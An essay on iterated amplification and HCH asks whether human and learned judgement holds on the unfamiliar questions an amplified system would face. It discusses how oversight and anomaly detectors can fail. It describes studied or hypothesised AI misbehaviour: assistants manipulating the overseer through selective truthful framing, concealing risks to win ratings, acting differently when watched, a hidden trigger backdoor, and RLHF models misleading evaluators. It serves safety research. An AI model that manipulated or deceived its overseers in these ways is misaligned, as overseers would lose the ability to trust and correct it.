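# Whether answers learned from people hold on the questions an amplified system would face

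## What an amplified system is and which questions it is asked

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system to answer questions too hard for any one person to answer or check. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it in online posts and papers from about 2016. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, copies of an AI assistant answer those, and the person combines the answers. Training then produces a better assistant that gives the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats. The method's supporters hope that enough cycles would yield a system far more capable than the person, while still relying on ordinary human judgement at every step. But people have practised using their judgement on only a narrow range of questions, and such a system would need answers to many others.

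### Why anyone would build a reasoner from human judgement

Training needs a signal that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The rules supply it when a program learns the board game Go, and people supply it when a program learns to label photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither works, such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system. Nobody can do these tasks well enough to demonstrate them, or take in enough of the situation to grade an attempt. A city could build the transit system and see how it performs, but each data point would take ten years. So developers fall back on a proxy such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that optimizes hard for the proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

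*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra 2018), a summary of Christiano's scheme, describes the same difficulty as a trade-off. If developers reward a system for broad outcomes, it can find strategies no person would have thought of, but the outcome they measure is never quite the one they want. Training it to imitate people is much less risky but limits how capable it can become. Amplification starts from imitation and tries to get past that limit, roughly as a chief executive with a large staff gets more done than they would alone.

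### The two steps

Call the person H, the overseer, and the assistant A. In the amplification step H receives a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, gets A's answer to it, and repeats this a fixed number of times before answering the original question. In the distillation step a model trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, until it can produce in one go what the slow group of H and its assistants worked out in many. That model becomes the next assistant:

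A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

In the 2018 version, the assistant begins by answering at random. H gets nothing useful from it, so the assistant first learns to copy the answers H can give alone. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for the assistant, which learns to copy those answers too. Cotra compares this to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program in which a network suggests moves, a search through many possible continuations finds better ones, and the network then trains to predict what the search will choose. But Go has an external standard, the result of the game, while the only standard for answers here is how H splits questions and weighs the replies.

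Because H's time is scarce, Christiano and colleagues added a second model that predicts H's decisions and used it to generate the training data. Their experiments were on toy puzzles, with a hand-written program in the role of H. The human answering function is the mapping from a question, along with any subanswers received so far, to what the overseer would reply or ask next. The learned copy is the model that trains on a finite sample of that mapping.

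"Copy" is a slightly generous word for the distilled model. Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019) points out that summaries usually present distillation as imitation, whereas Christiano and others working on the method mostly had reinforcement learning in mind, in which the model searches for answers that earn a high score. According to the discussion under the list, the first distilled model would be better than people at some things and worse at others, not "basically human" as readers might assume.

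### HCH, the idealised limit

If the rounds continued forever and all the training worked perfectly, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018, first posted in January 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer he would give if he could consult the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults further copies, forming a tree of people who each handle one question and pass an answer back up.

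The recursion has to end, and it does if Hugh only passes on questions smaller than his own, because some copy can then answer unaided. If he merely forwards his question, no copy ever does any work. When the questions do not shrink, more than one machine fits the definition. A commenter under the post, cousin_it, gave the example of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that there would then be a whole class of solutions and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

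He still thought HCH was the best available way to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) explains that the approach is attractive because the limit consists entirely of humans and developers can control what those humans do, so whatever drives the system towards one outcome over another ought to come from people. Whether that makes the system safe depends heavily on who those people are and what policy they follow.

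Christiano wants to preserve corrigibility from round to round, a weaker property than a perfect grasp of human values. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) uses the word as broadly as possible, for an agent that helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He argues that such an agent does not need to know exactly what H wants. Even if it has only a rough idea, it knows that H would prefer it to have a better one, so modest errors shrink over time when they might otherwise have grown. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

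If the argument works, it is a large part of the case for amplification. But Christiano cautions that his discussion of how an agent predicts its overseer's wishes applies mostly "on the training distribution", meaning the sort of questions the model was trained on. He also concedes that learned corrigibility cannot by itself protect against failures in how it was learned. Most of the dispute is about questions unlike those in training.

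### One policy question, three levels down

Christiano and colleagues sketch how a tree might compare two designs for a public transit system. The table shows a few branches of their sketch, lightly reworded. The last three rows are hypothetical additions of the kind a working tree would probably contain. The right-hand column gives a rough judgement of how familiar each question is.

| Level | Question | Do people ordinarily ask it? |
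|---|---|---|
| Top | Which of the two designs is better? | Yes |
| 1 | Which is more useful? | Yes |
| 1 | Which costs less in total? | Yes |
| 1 | What could go wrong with each? | Yes |
| 2, under cost | What will construction cost? | Yes, if they are engineers or auditors |
| 2, under cost | How should costs now weigh against costs decades away? | Yes, though mostly specialists |
| 3, under construction | Which past projects resemble this one, and what did they cost? | Yes |
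| 3, under costs now and later | How much do we prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, purely because it is sooner? | Seldom, and hardly ever as a number for someone else to use |
| 3, under construction | Judging by this one paragraph of a hundred-page proposal, how far will costs depart from those of past projects? | Only inside the tree |
| 2, under risks | One copy found a fatal fault in this design and another copy found none. Which report should count? | Only inside the tree |
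| 3, under the conflicting reports | Here are forty words from the proposal. Did the writer phrase them so that an assessor would miss a fault? | Only inside the tree |

Most of this is work that cities already pay people to do, which counts in the method's favour. The unfamiliar questions are usually still about familiar subjects, but they lack the usual context. An official who suspects that a proposal is misleading can read the rest of it, telephone the applicant and ask colleagues, whereas a member of the tree may have only forty words to go on. This is partly deliberate. Christiano and colleagues want the method to handle documents too large for H to read, so H splits a question without seeing the whole document and keeps splitting until each piece depends on an isolated fact. Some versions, called low-bandwidth oversight, make the pieces even smaller so that someone can test the possible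 inputs. Value judgements are unfamiliar for a different reason, which is that people make them tacitly all the time, but here somebody has to write one down for a stranger to apply.

Three levels is also very shallow. In the comments on Christiano's HCH post, cousin_it asked what a ten-level tree could achieve if each person had a day to think and could pass down ten questions. Counting the original question and ten levels below it, the tree would contain 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10¹⁰ questions, or about 11 billion. (If the original question counts as one of the ten levels, the total is 1.1 billion.) At a day each, 11 billion questions would take about 30 million years of work. A person who faced a new question every waking minute for eighty years would face about 28 million, so the tree contains roughly 400 lifetimes of questions. Many would be duplicates, since separate branches can need the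 same intermediate result.

Christiano guessed that a tree of about this size could go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. One of them was cousin_it, who argued that a day isn't enough even to get fluent in calculus. If Christiano's guess is about right, then somewhere in the middle of the tree, people who have never learned calculus are answering questions about pieces of a theory of curved spacetime.

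### Three sets of questions

Distribution shift usually means a difference between the questions developers used to train or test a system and the questions it receives in use. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, Plaut argues that distribution shift causes many safety failures and is inevitable in general settings. With amplification, the term can refer to either of two differences, because amplification involves three distinct sets of questions.

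Everyday questions are the ones people meet in life, so their judgement on them has had practice and at least some correction. Tree questions are the ones members of HCH would face. Training questions are the ones for which the learned copy received examples. "Which past projects resemble this one?" plausibly belongs to all three sets. The question about the forty words is a tree question that hardly anyone meets in life, and it is a training question only if the developers included it in the examples.

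Christiano and colleagues note that training has to cover the questions of real interest and every subquestion that comes up in answering them, and they make the designer responsible for this. The designers could work out all the subquestions beforehand for their toy puzzles, but they can't for a transit system, because H's next question depends on the assistant's last reply. The assistant also changes every round, so the tree questions that will matter in round twenty aren't yet determined in round one.

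### Two places where it can fail

When questions in the tree go beyond everyday ones, the human, H, may answer them badly. If shown the forty words, H might fall for them. Better training would not fix this, since a perfect copy of H would fall for them too.

Where tree questions go beyond training questions, the learned copy may depart from the person. H might have spotted the trick at once, while a model that saw only honest proposals in training approves the proposal. In principle, someone can detect this sort of failure by asking H the same question and comparing the answers. That check doesn't detect the other sort, because H would make the same mistake.

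Cotra lists conditions for the scheme to work, including that neither amplification nor distillation introduces goals of its own into an aligned system. Both gaps also appear in a recent essay by a long-standing sceptic of the method, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). A powerful AI would probably need billions or trillions of judgements about its plans, so a learned substitute must replace the human supervisor, and the essay's author asks what happens when the substitute "comes apart from the ground truth". The author also considers a plan for futuristic nanotechnology, written in jargon the supervisor has never heard, where even a faithful substitute would not know what to say. The essay treats this as a limit on what the AI can do, but it becomes a safety problem if the supervisor answers anyway.

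An assistant that stops reporting the risks it finds does more damage than one that makes an honest mistake about construction costs and leaves a city with a worse tram line. Its answers go into the training data for the next assistant, so the process that was supposed to correct errors passes them on.

The system changes along with the questions, because each round retrains the model. Christiano and colleagues observe that the mix of training questions determines how a model allocates its capacity. A model trained in round twenty on novel financing schemes may answer "which past projects resemble this one?" differently than it did in round three, when someone last checked. Every branch that relies on such simple questions would then change too.

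The questions may also be selected in ways that make rare failures more likely. Suppose the assistant gives a disastrous answer to one question in a billion. A tester who tried a million random questions would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing such an answer. A tree of 11 billion random questions would produce about eleven, though H might catch some of them. But an outsider who wants a contract can keep rewording a proposal until it passes. The system can have a similar effect without anyone intending harm. If it is asked for the design that assessors would rate highest and generates a few billion candidates, the winner may well be one whose description triggers a disastrous answer.

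## The view that the questions outgrow the training data

*Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that Christiano's approach was doomed, and listed several obstacles that he thought might make it fail. Two of them were that there may be no way to guarantee a property like corrigibility in the worst case, and that corrigibility may not protect against prediction errors as well as he was counting on. Half the money went to Wei Dai, for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. The clearest argument that a learned copy will fail on new questions is in a comment that didn't win.

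### Questions that nobody can sample yet

The commenter starts from the idea that every assistant has to recognize when a question falls outside the range it was trained on. It should pass those questions back towards the human overseer and answer the rest, and its answers can help train the next assistant. Passing back too many questions wastes the overseer's time. Answering a question that should have been passed back is dangerous, because later assistants learn from mistakes made during training, and mistakes made in use become bad actions.

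So the scheme needs a very good detector of unfamiliar questions. Developers could try to train one, but the questions change as the assistant becomes more capable. In the commenter's example, a weak system that runs a supply chain meets simple optimization problems, while a very strong one has to work out plans on the scale of taking over the world. To train the detector for level i, developers would need examples of the questions level i+N will face, but nobody has built the levels in between.

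In round three of the transit example, the developers can collect ordinary proposals for tram lines and train a detector with some odd ones they make up, with pages missing or costs in the wrong currency, but they can't collect the financing schemes that an assistant will devise in round twenty. Such a scheme might have all its pages and the right currency, and the detector could easily classify it as ordinary.

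The commenter says this would be harmless if a detector stayed reliable well beyond its training examples and the range of questions grew slowly enough to stay within that margin, but thinks this is very dangerous to assume. It would also help if answers were easy to check. A wrong proof does little damage if a program can verify proofs, but no such program exists for a city's transit policy.

Christiano replied that amplification handles an unfamiliar question mainly by breaking it into simpler pieces until the pieces are familiar, rather than by passing it back to earlier assistants. But he accepted the basic point that the distribution shifts as amplification proceeds, and that developers need a guarantee about a distribution they can't sample from. He called this "clearly pretty hard", though significantly easier than the full problem of alignment.

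That is a large concession, and his correction about the mechanism weakens it only slightly. Somebody still has to judge when a piece has become familiar enough to answer, and the trained system learns that judgement too, from the questions available at the time.

### How small failure rates add up

The commenter also argued that the danger gets worse with more levels. Let p be the chance that a given level answers at least one unfamiliar question it should have recognised. If the levels are independent and p is the same at each, the chance of at least one miss over n levels is:

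1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1% and 1,000 levels, the chance of at least one mistake is 63%. This chance grows roughly in proportion to depth at first, then flattens out as it nears 100%. The commenter is wrong to say that it grows exponentially, though the chance of avoiding any mistake does shrink exponentially with depth.

The rate also needn't stay the same. If it starts at 0.5% and halves at each level, the rates add up to no more than 1%. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed that sum, so it stays below 1% however many levels there are. The commenter gives a general condition, that the infinite sum of log(1 − pᵢ) must converge. This is the correct condition for the chance of never making a mistake to stay above zero, but that chance may still be small, as the last row below shows.

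| Chance of a miss at each level | Over 20 levels | Over 1,000 levels | Does the sum converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 2% | 63% | No |
| 0.5% at the first level, then halving | Just under 1% | Just under 1% | Yes |
| 0.5% divided by the number of the level | 1.8% | 3.7% | No |
| 50% at the first level, then halving | 71% | 71% | Yes |

The practical outcome depends on how large the rates are over the levels developers actually run, and there are reasons to expect them to move in either direction. Later assistants are more capable, so they may be better at noticing that something is strange, but they also encounter stranger things.

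A rate of 0.1% per level is demanding because each level handles many questions. If a level meets a million unfamiliar ones, it can miss only about one in a billion to stay within that rate. The levels also probably don't fail independently, since each assistant learns from the one before and may inherit its blind spots. Shared blind spots reduce the chance of at least one miss below 63%, and to 0.1% in the extreme case where either every level misses or none does. But in that case, any miss is shared by every level, so no level can catch another's mistake.

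The commenter suggested building a reliable detector separately, and researchers have since worked on something similar. Christiano posed the problem of mechanistic anomaly detection, which is to use a model's internal workings to detect when the model is behaving abnormally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) explains that this is attractive because the detector needs only a signal that something is out of the ordinary, so nobody has to understand all of the model's reasoning or guess beforehand what might trigger bad behaviour.

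*mad research update*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, describes tests on "quirky" language models with two ways of behaving, labelled Alice and Bob. The researchers trained a detector only on easy examples, then tested whether it could tell the two behaviours apart on hard ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 on average, and close to 0.99 where the models had learned to be strongly quirky. This is encouraging, because it shows that a detector can keep working under some distribution shift. But a score of 0.95 means that, given one normal and one abnormal case, the detector ranks them the wrong way round about one time in twenty, which is a far higher error rate than one in a billion. The researchers could also sample both the easy and the hard examples.

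### Aligned on which tasks, and with what powers

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion by asking what it means for a round of training to "preserve alignment". In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), he argues that alignment is nearly always conditional. A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence which messages people send or receive. A box-moving agent may be aligned only if it can't look more than sixteen moves ahead.

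Armstrong writes T[n] for the tasks that assistant A[n] will attempt and P[n] for the policies it can choose among, which he uses as a proxy for its power. He agrees that if A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], developers could probably find a process that makes A[n+1] aligned on T[n] using P[n] too. But the new assistant is meant to attempt more tasks and has more policies to choose among. The scheme needs A[n+1] to be aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1], and this doesn't follow from its alignment on T[n] using P[n].

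Under the P half of the argument, even a familiar question can become a new problem when the assistant gains new ways to answer it. "Which past projects resemble this one?" is harmless for an assistant that can only search an archive. If a later version can also write to contractors, it might get a better answer by promising one of them work. The question is identical to the one in the training set, so a detector that looked only at the question would miss the change.

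Context causes trouble too. Armstrong imagines an AI with the apparently harmless job of driving a good person to an important meeting, which has to decide whether it may run over a pigeon on the way. That could depend on whether the pigeon is a common one or the last male passenger pigeon. An assistant working on one small piece of a task often won't know. Sending every assistant the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing the work, and Armstrong thinks that writing out every trade-off in advance is as hard as the original alignment problem. (He also worries that assistants would learn to manipulate the overseer, which is a separate difficulty.)

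Christiano replied, as Armstrong reported later in 2018, that he meant something stronger by "alignment". In this sense, an aligned assistant won't take unaligned actions, and it will also assess a more powerful successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to do the same for the next one. Armstrong granted that this property carries over from round to round, because the definition requires it to, but he found it much harder to believe that any real assistant would have it. An assistant may be nice only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain policies.

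One reader gave the example of an AI that nobody has aligned on how much electricity it uses. Its power use starts at one watt and grows tenfold with each round of self-improvement. For several rounds nobody cares, but after ten it draws 10 gigawatts. A more hopeful reader thought a corrigible assistant might stay safe for many rounds, even if one that maximized a simple fixed goal would not.

Christiano hopes for this too, but it depends heavily on judging correctly whether each successor, which is more capable than any system before it, is still corrigible. Each round's judgement is about a system that didn't exist in the round before, so the check that is meant to protect against unfamiliar questions requires answering one.

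Smaller steps between assistants would make each check easier but require more checks. By the arithmetic above, halving the step size roughly doubles the number of levels, so it lowers the overall chance of a miss only if it cuts the chance at each level by more than half.

### What imitation with amplification would require

Wei Dai pressed Christiano on the same issue in a separate exchange. Christiano pictured people gradually dropping out of the training, with the system at time T also choosing the situations its successor at time T+1 practises on. If the system is aligned on the inputs it receives at time T, there is some hope that it will stay aligned on those it receives next. Dai didn't think this could work with imitation alone. He was less sure that it would fail with amplification, but still found it "pretty iffy" because it seemed to depend on at least four things.

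1. People can produce a small set of training data that represents the overseers' reasoning without missing an important part.
2. That reasoning is universal, so that every future task breaks down, step by step, into subtasks of the kind it covers.
3. At each round, the assistant knows how to break a task into subtasks that are in or near its own training distribution.
4. The system at time T can predict the questions at time T+1 well enough to generate training data for them.

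Christiano saw no reason to separate the two requirements about the overseers' reasoning, because he took the goal to be finding training data that describes a universal core of behaviour. Dai answered that they are separate risks. People's reasoning might not be universal, and even if it is, the data might capture too little of it. Dai seems right, since collecting more answers would help only with the second risk.

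Christiano thought that an assistant breaking down a task only needs something that points it back towards the tasks it is competent at, such as a suitable notion of simplicity, and doesn't need to know its own training distribution. Dai asked what happens if getting back to those tasks involves intermediate steps the assistant wasn't trained on. The financing scheme from round twenty may well reduce to familiar questions about interest and repayments, but somebody first has to decide how to split it, and an assistant that has never seen anything like it might leave out the clause that matters.

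Dai thought his last requirement was especially hard to meet because the world contains other agents, some of them hostile. He allowed that this might not be fatal if the system could detect unfamiliar inputs and ask for more training data, which again depends on the detector.

Christiano replied that hard-to-predict inputs aren't a problem in themselves. If a model behaves malignly on some input but not on the training distribution, it must be able to tell the two apart. The difficult cases are therefore inputs that a model can easily recognise but testers can't easily produce. He imagined a model that kills everyone if it receives an edict signed by the Pope, whose signature the testers can't forge. He proposed looking inside the model for such triggers.

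Dai objected that Christiano had earlier offered retraining and worst-case guarantees as separate approaches that might each work, but now seemed to need both. If developers can guarantee good behaviour on every possible input, they don't need constant retraining to keep the system aligned. If the guarantee covers only some inputs, the system still has to predict next round's questions well enough to ensure that the guarantee covers them.

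Christiano's inference also doesn't cover the AI that uses ten times more electricity every round. The inference fits a model that switches from good behaviour to bad, because something inside the model has to trigger the switch. The AI in this example follows one rule throughout, and the rule becomes disastrous when circumstances change, so there may be no trigger inside the AI to find.

### Which errors matter

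Christiano rejects the assumption, made in the argument so far, that every missed question is a disaster. He doesn't mind if an agent guesses wrong about what he wants, provided it keeps treating the guess as provisional and does nothing irreversibly bad because of it. He doesn't expect to prevent harmless errors in general, but he wants to rule out errors in which the agent stops cooperating.

Suppose an assistant underestimates the cost of a tunnel but says that it has never priced one through such soft ground. The overseer can then ask for a second estimate, but would have no reason to if the assistant had not mentioned the soft ground because proposals without it get higher ratings.

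The distinction greatly changes the odds. With a 1% chance of a miss at each of 1,000 levels, at least one miss is practically certain. If only one miss in a thousand is uncooperative, the chance of an uncooperative one is about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Christiano can accept the argument about future questions and still have hope. He thought that a smarter agent could recognise uncooperative failures, that a model which never commits them might be easy enough to learn, and that some combination of techniques would succeed. He added that this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme".

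Another commenter under *Prize for probable problems* argued that alignment depends heavily on decisions in extreme situations, which developers can't easily test. Christiano agreed that in unusual situations an agent will fall back on heuristics that were useful in training. He mainly wanted the agent to remain corrigible, and he thought corrigibility was probably a coherent idea and easy enough to learn. He suspected that his techniques could also prevent catastrophic failures outside the training distribution, but he was less confident about that.

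Another entrant gave a reason to doubt the optimistic half. The learned copy is trained on what the overseer does but not on the memories behind it. If an overseer rejects a proposal because it reminds her of a fraud she once investigated, the model gets only the proposal and the rejection, and has to attribute her decision to something in the text. So it could learn to *behave* corrigibly without learning what corrigibility is, and the behaviour might not survive a big change of context. The errors would be small and hard to see, and thousands of copies would carry them into the next round. This is speculative, and the same gap exists whenever one person learns from another, although people, unlike a model that only copies answers, can ask each other for reasons.

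The distinction between harmless and uncooperative errors is also less clear where the facts are new. An assistant has to know which actions are irreversible before it can avoid them. A perfectly cooperative one might recommend a thirty-year contract because it wrongly believes the city could cancel it.

### Whether "distribution shift" explains anything

Some researchers doubt that distribution shift is a useful way to describe these failures. In one forum discussion, a participant proposed that when a model misbehaves after deployment, it has usually either misbehaved in training without anyone noticing or met a situation too unlike its training. Another replied that this definition makes any catastrophe a distribution shift, since the model caused none in training. He compared it, in an analogy he admitted was unfair, to saying that humans are dangerous because some of them now live in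 different places from where they evolved. Most harmful human behaviour does happen in those places, but the danger comes from how people think.

The charge of emptiness goes a bit too far, because some failures are present in training but look good. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* gives the example of flattery, which models may learn because it works on their supervisors without their realising it. If a flattering model later talks an official into a terrible decision, the catastrophe comes from behaviour that was already present in training and that better supervision might have caught. The participant who proposed the two categories also allowed for failures that fit neither, such as amplification settling into some bad stable pattern.

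But the objection is right that unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why a model fails. Suppose the assistant approves a misleading proposal in round twenty. It may have seen only honest proposals in training, in which case examples of dishonest ones should help. Or it may have learned to approve whatever nobody will check, and then the same examples could teach it to check more carefully whether it is being watched. Both failures involve a new situation, but they need different remedies. Christiano disliked the phrase "anomaly detection" for a related reason. It implies that the process generating the questions has changed, and a catastrophic failure can happen without such a change.

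The argument about future questions still holds, because it doesn't depend on why models fail. At level i, developers can't test how the system will behave at level i+N, whether a failure there would come from ignorance or bad motives. The argument gives them no reason to think that the system *will* fail, but it does mean that good behaviour so far is weaker evidence than it looks.

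## The view that people's own judgement fails on unfamiliar questions

If the learned copy answered every question in every round exactly as H would, the failures in the last section would disappear, but the system could still go badly wrong because H could be wrong. Wei Dai calls this kind of trouble "human safety problems". He thinks many of the faults that researchers look for in AI systems probably have counterparts in people, so designers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe and then try to show that each more powerful assistant preserves that safety. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on the idea, quotes a harsher description, in which a person is like a badly designed AI that has only passed certain tests "for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

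### The creatures in the computer game

Dai imagines someone in the future who is playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovers that it has accidentally evolved a species of creatures that seem to be sentient. He asks whether anyone should trust their gut on questions like these:

- May the player shut the game down?
- May the player shut it down after saving it? What if they never plan to resume it?
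- What if they can't save it, but could recreate the same creatures from a stored number and don't intend to?
- If other copies of the game contain the same creatures and will run forever, may the player shut down this one?
- If two identical copies are running on one computer, may the player delete one of them?
- Does the player have to prevent the creatures' suffering, or give them happier lives than they would otherwise have had?

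Leaving the game on isn't a safe choice for the player, because if shutting it down is fine, leaving it on could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

Most people have strong intuitions about killing and hardly any about switching off a game. They have had no practice judging cases where a death is reversible or the victim has an exact duplicate. A tree that advised on the use of very powerful computers would need answers to such questions, and even perfect copies of H would have the same intuitions as H.

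One reader tried to answer with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that it is wrong to destroy unique knowledge or perspectives irreversibly. On this view the player may stop a saved game if there is a chance of resuming it, and may delete duplicates if the resources are needed. Dai responded with a case in which two creatures live in separate computers with no contact, except that one can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. The attacker never had access to the victim's knowledge and loses nothing by destroying it, so the principle gives it no reason to hold back. The reader replied that the principle made sense in a variety of real situations and didn't have to cover every imaginable one. That is a fair defence of the principle, but it rather concedes Dai's point that a rule summing up people's judgements about ordinary cases may be useless outside them.

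Another commenter asked what it could mean for someone's values to give the wrong answer. People can check an image classifier against what is in the picture, but there may be nothing outside a person's values to check them against. Christiano's description of the problem suggests it means that people behave badly on some inputs by the standards of an idealised version of themselves that they would endorse. An answer about the game is then a mistake if the same person would reject it after enough time and thought. This doesn't require an objective moral truth, but it assumes that the person's views would settle with more thought.

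Some philosophers have the more radical worry that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that discredits them. Dale and Saad discuss arguments for this view in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. If such arguments succeed, people could be confident and consistent but still mistaken, even on familiar questions.

How much this matters for amplification depends on how common the bad answers are. Dai used to think of them as similar to software bugs, which turn up in rare cases. He came to believe that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible inputs, surrounded by a lot of bad behaviour. A researcher who debated this with him thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seems, because image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on, whereas people's explicit reasoning has worked well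 in environments far from the one they evolved in.

The successes of human reasoning are the best reason to think Dai is too pessimistic, but many of them came with feedback. An engineer who reasons badly about a bridge finds out when it collapses, while someone who reasons badly about deleting a duplicate gets no comparable feedback.

### Instinct and reflection

Dai had listed moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. The commenter cousin_it argued the opposite, that reflection is the dangerous part and low-level instincts keep it in check. For example, someone's grand theory of society may imply that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, while they feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

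Dai agreed that reflection goes wrong pretty often, but saw no alternative to learning to do it better, because the narrow training of people's instincts had caused the problem. He later suggested that instinct and reasoning should each act as a safety check on the other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. This seems better than relying on either alone, but Dai pointed out weaknesses. Both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted. People can also be so confident in one that it overrides the other, and it isn't clear what they should do while they are confused. He suggested that Nazism and cults might be cases where some people got past these checks in others, and he doubted that the checks would hold against something that searched much harder for a way past them.

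Dividing up the work may weaken them further. Suppose one member of the tree estimates how many households are in the way of a tram line, another finds the cheapest legal way to move them, and a third works out the best week to start. None of these questions is likely to trouble anyone's conscience. H might object on seeing the whole plan, but only if the final answer still makes it clear that the plan is to evict a neighbourhood.

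### Manipulation without lies

By the later rounds, H can't follow the problem unaided and has to rely on assistants to summarise the situation and predict what each policy would do. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* compares H to a king with all-seeing ministers. If the assistants coordinate their lies, they control H's decisions completely. Armstrong thinks it is a more severe problem that they could also do this by telling the truth.

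Suppose H has to decide whether to approve a tunnel. One assistant reports that four in five similar tunnels opened no more than a year late, and another that one in five opened more than a year late. The two reports state the same fact, but H may well approve the tunnel after the first and reject it after the second. A rule against lying wouldn't help, because both reports are true, and nobody has defined an "informative" summary precisely enough to settle which wording to use. If the same training gave the assistants the same slight preference for tunnels, their summaries would all favour tunnels without the assistants conspiring.

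Armstrong describes how such a tendency could arise without anyone intending it. In his example, H asks several assistants for a plan and stops as soon as one offers a plan H likes. Distillation then selects for whatever produces acceptable plans fastest, and after a few more rounds that could be an assistant that is extremely good at manipulating H. If H starts looking for corrupted assistants, training selects for those that look uncorrupted. Some of them will be uncorrupted, but a corrupted assistant may find it easier to appear saintly than an honest one does. Armstrong thought developers could easily patch these problems, but he doubted that they would ever know they had found every problem of this kind.

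H's preferences are also partly contradictory and partly unfinished, so there may be no neutral way to inform H. H might value both quiet streets and fast journeys without having decided how to trade them off. H will then tend to favour whichever one the summary brings to mind, and the next assistant will learn from that decision.

Dai replied that Christiano's scheme relies on corrigible assistants, which are supposed to learn corrigibility from H, so it won't work if H is a religious fanatic. Armstrong said he had many reasons to doubt the strong form of corrigibility, and that it wouldn't resolve H's inconsistent values anyway.

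### How easily people are misled

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports something close to Armstrong's mechanism in small models. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common training method that rewards a model for outputs people would approve of, usually as predicted by a second model. The researchers tested how this training affected people's ability to judge the outputs.

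In one task, 35 evaluators read a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The reward for the reading task came either from people's judgements of similar arguments or from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because they had found that evaluators mostly relied on simple tests.

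| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate in any of the three cases, but they became more convincing when they were wrong. In the first case, the evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time on a question with two answers. They were still trying, as they used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

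Wen and colleagues found that the trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The models' incorrect programs were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' tests. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem.

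The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. An overseer with a whole day might have caught many of the errors. But people's judgement failed on ordinary reading and programming tasks once training had shaped the answers to win approval, so it can fail on familiar questions when the answers are unusual.

More recent evidence concerns much stronger systems that were trying to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings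 with that of people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than random members of the public did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 further than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for a £1,000 prize. Further coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but improved their results by only about a point, which could have been chance.

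Two of the findings bear directly on overseers. People were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making false claims. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand, at 7.0 points against 5.4. An overseer facing unfamiliar questions would presumably belong to that group.

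A third finding gives some support to keeping messages small. Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about fifty words, sent no faster than a debater would send them. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. That is a large improvement, but the AI was still as persuasive as an elite debater, who can change people's minds.

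In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for politics but much less so for amplification, where H's answer becomes training data even if H later changes their mind.

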